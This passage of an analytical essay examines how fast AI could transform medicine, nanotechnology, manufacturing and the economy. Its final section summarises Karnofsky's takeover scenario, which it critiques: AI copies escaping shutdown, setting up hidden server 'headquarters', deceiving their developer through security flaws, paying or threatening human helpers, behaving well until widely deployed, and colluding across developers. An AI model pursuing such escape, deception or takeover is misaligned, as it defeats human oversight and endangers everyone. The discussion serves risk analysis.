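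These results suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules that behave as a drug should, but not at predicting which ones would cure a disease. Predicting that depends on understanding the disease, and the data for that are often missing, as Kelly would expect. Today's AI systems are much stronger than the ones behind these drugs. But trials take years, so even if current models are far better at choosing treatments, they will be out of date long before there is evidence from patients.

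Faster design alone would not bring new medicines quickly. If a drug takes four years to design and test in the laboratory and eight years in trials, making the first stage instant would cut the total from 12 years to eight. Choosing better drugs to test could help more, because fewer would fail. If twice as many drugs succeeded, companies would need half as many trials for each new medicine, although each trial would take as long as before. Amodei thinks AI could also make trials cheaper and reduce the need for them, for example by finding early signs that a treatment works. Researchers would first have to show that those signs predict the outcome patients care about. For a drug meant to prevent dementia, they would have to wait until some of the people who did not take it developed the disease.

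## How quickly could an AI turn designs into machines and factories?

Once an AI had a working design, people or machines would still have to build it. New factories take months or years, and even robots that built copies of themselves and doubled in number every year would take a decade to multiply a thousandfold. Only molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, might be fast enough for the week-long transformation that Yudkowsky described. Experiments in 2026 showed that some of its basic chemistry works, but they joined only a few atoms at a time.

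### Drexler and Smalley

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a technique called mechanosynthesis. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. In Drexler's later designs, the smallest machines make tiny parts, and conveyors carry these to larger machines that join them into bigger parts. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop such a factory, describes one that might fit on a desk, run on electricity and simple fuels such as natural gas, and could make more factories.

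Drexler expected these factories to be extremely productive because smaller parts complete each movement faster. If engineers shrank a factory's moving parts by a factor of a million, each part could work a million times as often, and each kilogram of machinery would produce a million times as much.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley wrote in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit around a reaction and that the atoms would stick to them. Baum (2003) published the two men's letters to each other in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that a machine has to position only the molecule,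 because the atoms in it are already bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley then asked what the machine would use instead. Enzymes, the proteins that control reactions in living things, are precise enough, but the known ones need water and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that engineers would choose reactions that work when a machine pushes the molecules together. In the final letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably. This was a better objection than the one about fingers, and only experiments could show how many reactions would work.

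### From diamond to silicon

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) reviews the evidence behind Yudkowsky's scenario of tiny machines that kill everyone. titotal, a computational physicist, found that Yudkowsky had apparently coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but that scientists had seriously studied building with diamondoid, a family of strong, cage-like carbon molecules. The first experiments went badly. The Nanofactory Collaboration began working on diamondoid in the early 2000s and hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030, but as far as titotal could tell, all its listed publications were theoretical.

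One of its papers simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand away. The carbon can easily stay stuck to the tool, and in the simulation the better of two designs failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

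The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got far enough to find out. After ten months it had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can often fix it by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The team switched to silicon. titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever worked.

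Some of that pessimism is now out of date. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has continued the work with Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the two leading figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration. Its researchers stand molecules upright on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. They lower a flat silicon chip until the carbon bonds to it, then pull the chip away. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the carbon ended up in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and added a second pair to one already on the chip, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

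The company also made a tool for removing atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's original tool sometimes deposited carbon and sometimes removed a silicon atom. The researchers replaced one atom in the tool and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that these experiments support Drexler's central claim against Smalley. Biostasis has a stake in that conclusion, since it hopes nanotechnology will one day revive people frozen after death, but the results do support it on this point, because they show that Smalley's list contains at least a few reliable reactions.

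A factory would need far more reactions and much greater reliability. If each step works 93% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing 100 steps is less than one in a thousand. For an even chance of completing a million steps, each step could fail only about once in 1.4 million tries. The researchers can inspect each result and have sometimes removed a stray atom, so mistakes need not ruin the structure. But the carbon experiments took place in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero. Each tool also changes when it reacts, so the next step needs a fresh one.

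The work is also slow. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory took 25 hours to arrange 37 molecules on copper. Each attempted move took about a minute, and a person occasionally had to repair the microscope tip. At one atom a minute, a machine would take about 1,900 years to place a billion atoms, enough for a speck of diamond smaller than most bacteria. At Drexler's calculated rate of a million operations a second, it would take about 17 minutes. Self-copying machines could divide the work among huge numbers of arms, but somebody would have to build the first machine with slower tools.

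A superintelligence might find better reactions and choose its experiments well. titotal's 60-year guess assumes research continues at its present rate, so it is little help in estimating how long a superintelligence would take. titotal also considered AI, but only over about a decade and without an intelligence explosion, and expected experiments to stay slow because of the need to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment.

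### What living cells prove

Bacteria are strong evidence that self-copying molecular machines are possible. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes them as tiny machines that take apart the matter around them and rebuild it into copies of themselves. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. At that rate, one becomes more than a million after 20 generations, in less than seven hours.

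Some bacteria copy themselves within an hour, so physics allows machinery that does this, though bacteria need suitable food and soon run out of it. Their existence doesn't show that a machine made of rigid carbon parts could copy itself as quickly from sunlight and air, or that it could build a computer or a power station. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he doubted that anything could match their precision and also make the materials of modern industry.

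In 2003, Drexler proposed starting with biology's methods and moving beyond them. Engineers would design molecules that assemble themselves into simple machines in liquid, then use those machines to control further reactions and build better machines. Yudkowsky's mail-order story follows much the same path, but Drexler described it as a large engineering project with many stages. titotal doubts that the biological stage would help much, because a soft protein machine holding a carbon tool would have the same trouble with tools that stick together.

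AI has made the first stage easier, because it can now predict the shapes of many proteins and design new ones that stick to chosen targets. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) counts protein prediction and design among the advances that have made the foundations of Drexler's vision real, but describes the nanofactory itself as a long-term goal.

The later stages have changed much less. Knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to make it work as part of a programmable machine, let alone to make that machine build with something other than protein. Mechanosynthesis also has no dataset comparable to the known protein structures AlphaFold 2 learned from. For example, the success rates Cowie and colleagues report for building carbon patterns come from 351 operations. An AI would have to estimate the missing results by calculation or do the experiments.

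### Robots that build robots

Without nanotechnology, an AI would have to expand ordinary industry. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages, ending with nanotechnology. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories can copy itself about once a year with current physical technology.

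Doubling every year would be extraordinarily fast for an economy, but it is slow compared with the most extreme takeoff scenarios. At that rate, a million robots would become two million after one year, 32 million after five and about a billion after ten. The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) would take at different speeds.

| Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
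|---|---|
| One year | 10 years |
| One year at first, then 20% less each time | 4.5 years |
| Six months | 5 years |
| One week | 10 weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to shorten because manufacturers become more efficient as they gain experience. A superintelligence might learn more from each robot it built, but this would not necessarily make an enormous difference. If it learned ten times as much, it would need only a tenth as many robots to reach a given level of efficiency. With the number of robots doubling every year, it would get there a little over three years sooner. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for doubling times as short as a week, though nobody has seen an industry of any size grow that fast. It also discusses the natural resources that could limit growth.

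The one-year estimate has some independent support. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and on their equipment and buildings. Binder replaced human labour with robots and computer chips, which the economy also had to produce, and calculated how fast the economy could grow if all spare output went into expansion. Output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive had little effect, because they were a small part of the total.

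Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be of little use without workers to run them. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

These figures describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level, even with AI that can do any human job. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He assumes the production methods of 2017, which is cautious because AI would probably improve them. But he also assumes that machines can do every physical job. He argues that a few exceptions would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from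 the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Those workers would have to move to the remaining jobs and learn to do them.

### How long factories take

Construction times are a better guide to what could happen in the first few years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives figures for car and robot factories. The table adds a chip plant and a data centre, with dates from the companies that built them.

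| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, inside an existing factory building | About 4 months |
| New robot factory in China, with unlimited money | 6–9 months |
| Tesla's Shanghai car plant, from groundbreaking to trial production | 8 months |
| Conversion of Ford's Louisville plant to electric cars | 8–10 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
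| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona, from the start of construction to volume production | About 3½ years |

xAI was unusually fast and began with a finished building. Most of the work in a new factory is installing the equipment, testing it and getting the process to run properly. AI could shorten this by finding faults sooner. It could also plan deliveries and prepare designs before construction starts, but heavy machines would still have to be made and shipped.

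The best argument for faster change is the record of countries at war. Denain and Rivière measured how much annual production grew before and after a sudden rise in demand.

| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
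| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

The United States made military vehicles in converted car factories, so it already had many of the buildings, tools and workers it needed. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with urgent government funding. If fighter production had kept growing 2.8-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would have taken almost seven years, and the country would have run out of car plants to convert long before then.

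Robot production is starting from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. The parts that most limit production are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. If all the world's suitable reducers went into humanoids, manufacturers could make about 500,000 robots a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

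The researchers also considered what would happen if robots became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Ten million humanoids would equal about 0.3% of the world's human workforce. These forecasts assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, without superintelligent help or many robots building robots, so they are a poor guide to the fastest possible pace but a better one to the initial delay before an AI has robots to work with.

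### What robots can do now

Robots also have to become good enough to replace workers. Carmakers have tried humanoid robots on production lines, where even a low failure rate would matter. If a robot handled 1,000 parts in a shift and failed on 4% of them, somebody would have to deal with 40 failures.

General-purpose language models are increasingly able to control robots at a high level. According to Binder, they already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other AI systems learn finer movements from recordings of people operating machines by remote control. These systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

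Binder argues that poor control has limited robots more than poor hardware has. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots, so the machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. He adds that factories could redesign tasks to suit simple grippers, so robots would not need human-like hands. If control is the main limit, better software could make existing robots more useful overnight, but it would not increase their number. Denain and Rivière note that most humanoids sold so far have gone to research or marketing because they can do little useful work.

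Price would probably not be the main obstacle. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. This calculation assumes the robot works as fast as a person and almost never stops, and most of today's humanoids fall well short of that.

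### Borrowing human hands

Before robots were ready, an AI could begin expanding industry by telling people what to do. Through a headset and camera, it could guide a new worker through an unfamiliar repair, spot a mistake and explain how to fix it. This would help most when the worker lacks knowledge, and less with a job such as welding, where much of the skill comes from practice. It also would not make anyone's hands much faster.

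Starting a large robot industry would take surprisingly few workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories capable of making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run, not counting those who make the parts. Most jobs would not need advanced skills, and people could train while the factories were being built. An AI with money could hire that many workers, but it would still have to wait for buildings, machine tools and reducers.

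Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold rise in physical output would require much more. If three times as many people did physical work, perhaps because AI had taken over their office jobs, each would still have to produce more than three times as much as physical workers do now. Factories that run one shift a day could triple their output without new machines by running three. Many steel mills, chip plants and power stations already run day and night, so they would have to expand or become much more efficient.

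In Binder's model, growth starts much more slowly, with total output taking several years to double. The difference depends largely on how much AI could improve production methods, which his model holds fixed. Nobody has tested having AI direct a whole industry, so a tenfold rise within a few years remains a guess. Binder expects such a boom to cause shortages first. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, more people might take factory jobs, and the prices of physical goods would rise before robots made them cheap.

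## How quickly do new capabilities spread through work and the economy?

AI companies can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people within a day, but employers take years to reorganise work around it. More than a billion people used AI by late 2026, yet economists could barely detect its effect on productivity. AI companies are the main exception, because they use their own models before anyone else can. AI progress could therefore accelerate inside a few companies while most of the economy changes slowly.

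### From capability to output

A new AI capability makes an economy more productive only after a developer trains a model that has it, a company offers it in a product, people use the product, and their output rises. The delays between these stages have ranged from a day to several years.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to product | GPT-3 (2020) to ChatGPT (November 2022), the first hugely popular product based on such a model | About two and a half years |
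| Capability to product | A better model for an existing chatbot | As little as a day |
| Product to first use | ChatGPT's first 100 million users | About two months |
| First use to regular use | "Thinking" models in ChatGPT | Under 1% of users a day after almost a year |
| Use to higher output | AI at firms in four rich countries | Nine in ten executives saw no effect after three years |

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. They think ChatGPT's first two months mostly showed how many people were curious about it. Growing from 100 million to 200 million users took about another year. Growth later picked up again, so that slow year was a poor guide to how many people would eventually use AI. It is better evidence of how long people take to find regular uses for a new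 tool.

Their figure for reasoning ("thinking") models comes from before August 2025. Use of these models rose dramatically that month, when GPT-5 began to choose a model automatically, so users no longer had to pick one from a menu. OpenAI removed that obstacle with one software update, but laws, budgets and working habits take longer to change.

### The case for slow change

The best-known argument for gradual change is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and diffusion. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their argument, describes diffusion as changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms. Each stage can only go so fast,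 and a better model does not remove most of these limits.

Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that these systems often failed in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, which took far longer to develop than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

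Tests can mislead a hospital about how well an AI system works. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study of sepsis software from Epic, a large supplier of medical records systems. When the software had only data from before patients received tests or treatment, it predicted sepsis no better than a coin toss. It had probably looked accurate because later records contained signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Today's AI is far more capable, but a hospital could make the same mistake when testing it.

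Rare errors also take a long time to measure. Suppose an AI saves a shop $5 on each customer's question, and a wrong answer costs $20. The shop comes out ahead if the AI is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Now suppose an AI saves a hospital $50 a patient, but each missed illness costs $1 million. The hospital comes out ahead only if the AI misses fewer than one patient in 20,000. To be 95% sure of that, the hospital would have to see it handle about 60,000 patients without a single miss. Even if a developer reached that reliability overnight, a hospital could need a year or more to confirm it.

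Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't causing the delay. Earlier technology has already made many office tasks faster, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In fields such as law, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the case may end no sooner.

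For these reasons, they argued in 2025 that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, since AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They also accepted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) emphasizes this condition more. In it, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" something such as self-improvement breaks the pattern, but still expected that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

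Their argument is strong against predictions that the whole economy will change within months of a breakthrough, but much weaker against the prediction that AI research will accelerate. An AI company that wants to use its own model for research needs no regulator's approval, has staff who already know how to use it, and can usually repeat a failed experiment.

### Why AI might spread faster

AI could help companies adopt it, which older technologies could not do. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and train their workers to get the most out of electric motors. An AI agent could read a company's manuals, write the software that connects it to the company's systems, and learn the job from past records. Once one copy had learned the job, the company could run a thousand more. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called this kind of AI a "drop-in remote worker" because an employer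 could use it without first reorganising the office.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that nobody has explained why AI could not learn any particular human task, including the management of other AIs. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing a job and add the recordings to the next model's training data. If AI could manage the changeover too, organisations would need far less time to learn how to use it. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

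AI companies can also skip most of the usual delays. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AI 2027, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect progress to depend on experience with products in the real world. Companies already use models internally before release, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed was based partly on unreleased models. Public adoption could therefore be slow without slowing research, at least until the company needed more revenue to buy chips.

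There are limits to how far AI can speed up its own adoption. An agent might learn a bank's software in an hour, but the bank still has to give it access to accounts and accept responsibility for its mistakes. Competition could push managers to do this sooner. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. This would happen quickly in online services, but a new airline would still need aircraft and a licence.

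In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise both people who assume a superintelligence would simply remove obstacles to adoption and people who treat those obstacles as permanent. In their example, identifying clinical trials as the bottleneck in medicine is only a starting point, because governments could change the rules and researchers could find faster ways to test drugs. How long adoption takes therefore depends partly on political choices, which makes it hard to predict from past technologies.

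### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of firms' AI use, covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, with higher rates at younger and more productive firms. But nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

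The executives expected more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Even the executives' forecast adds less than half a percent to productivity a year, which is tiny compared with the changes in a fast-takeoff scenario. But the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, before the large improvements in AI later in 2026. They may also overlook small gains, such as an employee saving an hour a week.

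Light use explains much of the result. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. A simple formula gives the effect on total output:

gain in output = share of working time spent using AI × extra output during that time

Someone who uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week uses it for just under 4% of their working time. If AI doubled their output during those hours, their total output would rise by just under 4%. If it raised their output during those hours by a quarter, the total would rise by less than 1%. Narayanan made a similar point in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, using American figures from 2024. About 40% of adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. This calculation doesn't cover agents that work unattended, so it will become less useful as firms delegate whole tasks to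 them.

Two American studies from later in 2026 also found that most firms had changed little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and consisted mostly of paying for subscriptions. They think productivity gains have been slow to appear partly because the extra revenue arrives late. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

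Changes outside work have also been small for most people. Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*. He thinks earlier technological revolutions were easier to notice because they gave people new goods, whereas many people use AI mainly as a better search engine or a way to make amusing pictures.

### Productivity, GDP and jobs

US output per hour has grown faster in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues found that most of the speedup came before generative AI could have caused it. They think AI has had a small effect on productivity across the economy so far.

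Output per hour can rise for reasons unrelated to better technology, so economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and equipment cannot explain. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a version that also removes the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively. This measure grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew roughly 2.5%. Estimates for a single year are imprecise, but these are hard to reconcile with a large gain from AI.

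Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculates that output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and slightly faster recently. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since then. He gave these estimates in a July interview with a Chinese business news site (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He divides firms into three groups. Most have not adopted AI on a large scale, perhaps 10% have made large gains, and some are temporarily less productive because they employ people to work out how to use it. Economists call a temporary fall followed by a rise a J-curve. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. At 2.5%, output per hour would double in about 28 years, compared with about seven at 10%.

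Spending on AI has had a clearer effect on the economy than using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody has used the chips inside. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that and added nothing directly to American output. He concluded that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more.

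Those estimates come from one model and exclude any productivity gains from AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". The boom may also have held back other investment by raising interest rates. Spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year. AI may eventually expand industry, with or without robots, but that expansion had not begun in the United States by late 2026.

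GDP also misses some of what people gain from AI, because a free chatbot adds little to it however useful it is. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would accept to give up chatbots. The results suggest that the benefit to users is substantially greater than AI companies' revenue. But this unmeasured benefit cannot explain why so few executives see an effect inside their own firms.

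The effects on jobs have been small too. Carollo and colleagues found some evidence that AI was affecting early-career workers and a few narrow occupations in the United States, but they think most of the transition is still ahead. Furman also sees signs of disruption among young workers and in particular industries, but not across the wider labour market.

Employment can even rise while AI does more of the work. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that people had expected AI to make radiologists useless because it can read X-rays and other scans. Instead, he said, hospitals want more radiologists, who can handle far more images with AI's help. This is one example, not a measurement, but it is plausible if faster reading makes scans cheaper and hospitals order more of them.

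### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could accelerate even while AI's economic effects remain small, because the two may depend on different capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for AI to keep advancing AI research, even if it gets no better at running a hotel or negotiating a contract.

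They express the difference with two conditions, which in simplified form are:

algorithms keep accelerating if L > 1

broad capabilities keep accelerating if L + s > 1

L measures how strongly better algorithms feed back, through narrow capabilities, into further improvements. s measures how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve, and is negative if the benefit shrinks. Suppose L is 1.2 and s is −0.3. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster, but growth in broad capabilities would slow because L + s would be only 0.9.

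The benefit could shrink because developers lack data for many ordinary jobs, or because nobody can automatically check whether the AI did them well. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

The division between narrow and broad capabilities is less clear in practice than in the equations. Programming is a narrow capability in this sense, but it is also valuable to the rest of the economy. AI that was good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. AI research may also require some broad skills. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in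 a test of open-ended research. If choosing good research questions requires the same judgement as other professional work, AI's ability to speed up AI research could stall until it acquires that judgement.

Economic data alone cannot show whether AI lacks broad capabilities or firms have been slow to use them. The leading models' failures in Epoch's test of office work suggest that AI lacks them, while Furman believes people use only a small part of what existing models can do. The answer matters for how suddenly the economy could change. If firms have been slow, they could catch up even without better AI. If AI lacks the capabilities, output might rise little until a better model arrived, and then rise faster than earlier adoption would suggest.

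### When the bottleneck moves

In software security, AI now finds flaws faster than people can patch them. After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm that it is real, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else and release it, and then users have to install it. Suppose a team can patch ten flaws a week and people used to report eight. If AI raises that to 100, the team patches only two more a week, and its backlog grows by 90 a week. Scientists whose untested hypotheses are piling up have much the same problem.

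The team could also use AI to write and test the patches. If the team then released 100 a week, the delay would come from installing them. Web browsers update themselves, so most users get a patch within days. A hospital may first have to check that an update won't disable a scanner. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, most of them unpatched. The attack disrupted many British hospitals.

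Automatic updates would remove some of this delay, but owners would have to trust them and replace machines too old to receive them. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an AI finds it, but defenders have to write a patch and get it installed, so faster discovery could make many computers less safe until defenders catch up.

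## Could an AI short of omnipotence still gain decisive power?

To overpower people, an AI would need enough copies of itself, money, human help and access to computers, but not almost unlimited command over matter. People might willingly give it much of what it needed. But a very capable AI could lack all of these, and it would probably have rivals. The leading developers' publicly released models were close in capability in 2026. If AI research sped up tenfold, though, a lead of a few months could become a lead of years.

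Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor override all others. The actor could be an AI, or a company or government that controls one. It would only have to be stronger than everyone who opposed it, which is a much lower standard than being able to do anything physics allows.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case that an AI could gain decisive power without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do from a computer, but nothing more. He assumes that its copies all want to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would.

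His argument depends on numbers. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that can afford the training can also afford a great many copies:

years of work = training compute ÷ compute needed to run one copy for a year

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running each copy of the AI takes 10¹⁴ a second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took three months, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at a time. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips.

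These inputs are very uncertain, and they come from a forecast in which such an AI arrives around 2036. If each copy needed ten times as much compute, there would be 30 million copies. More recent estimates are also large. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run the millions of fast copies he imagined in his 2024 essay. At the bottom of his range, a million copies working at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people. Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI is similar, at the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

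*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a company releasing a model starts as many copies as its customers need. If a million copies of some model could take over, that many might therefore be running soon after the model existed. The supplement acknowledges that today's copies do not all work together.

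Running many copies of itself would not be enough to give an AI power. Large populations of people rarely act together. Identical copies might cooperate more easily, but they would share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one might fool them all. They would also run on chips that people own and can switch off.

### Money, helpers and stolen access

Karnofsky argues that AIs facing an off switch would look for a "headquarters", a place where they could run servers without anybody shutting them down. They might make money by trading or inventing things, then pay, threaten or persuade people to rent property for them. The site would belong to a human on paper. The AIs might also use security flaws to trick the company running them into thinking they were working on its projects while they worked on their own. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate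 to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.

Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of AIs low would not remove the danger, because it would leave a lot of spare computing power for rent. One escaped AI with a human accomplice could rent some of it, earn money and rent more. To outsiders, the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm.

Human criminals already do most of these things, and many of them get caught. Recruiting helpers is particularly risky. If an AI approached 10 million people, and one in 10,000 agreed to help while one in 1,000 reported the approach, it would gain 1,000 helpers and the authorities would receive 10,000 reports. An AI would do better to choose a few people carefully, or to pose as a normal employer whose staff didn't know they were working for an AI.

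The evidence for computer intrusion is better. In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into real companies' systems during tests. To gain lasting power, an AI would also have to stay hidden, or keep control after the owners noticed and began disconnecting machines.

AIs would need the least skill to gain decisive power if people gave them control. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly including in vehicles, robots and weapons. Hostile AIs could behave well until enough of them were in place. He accepts that there would probably be warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

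A common objection is that many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so no single system could defeat the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance would not protect people if the AIs on every side joined forces against them. That is a large assumption, because AIs from rival developers might want different things, and any of them could betray the plot for a reward. Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would coordinate, beyond noting that they could email one another. They would also need a reason to trust the replies.

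### Capability is not power

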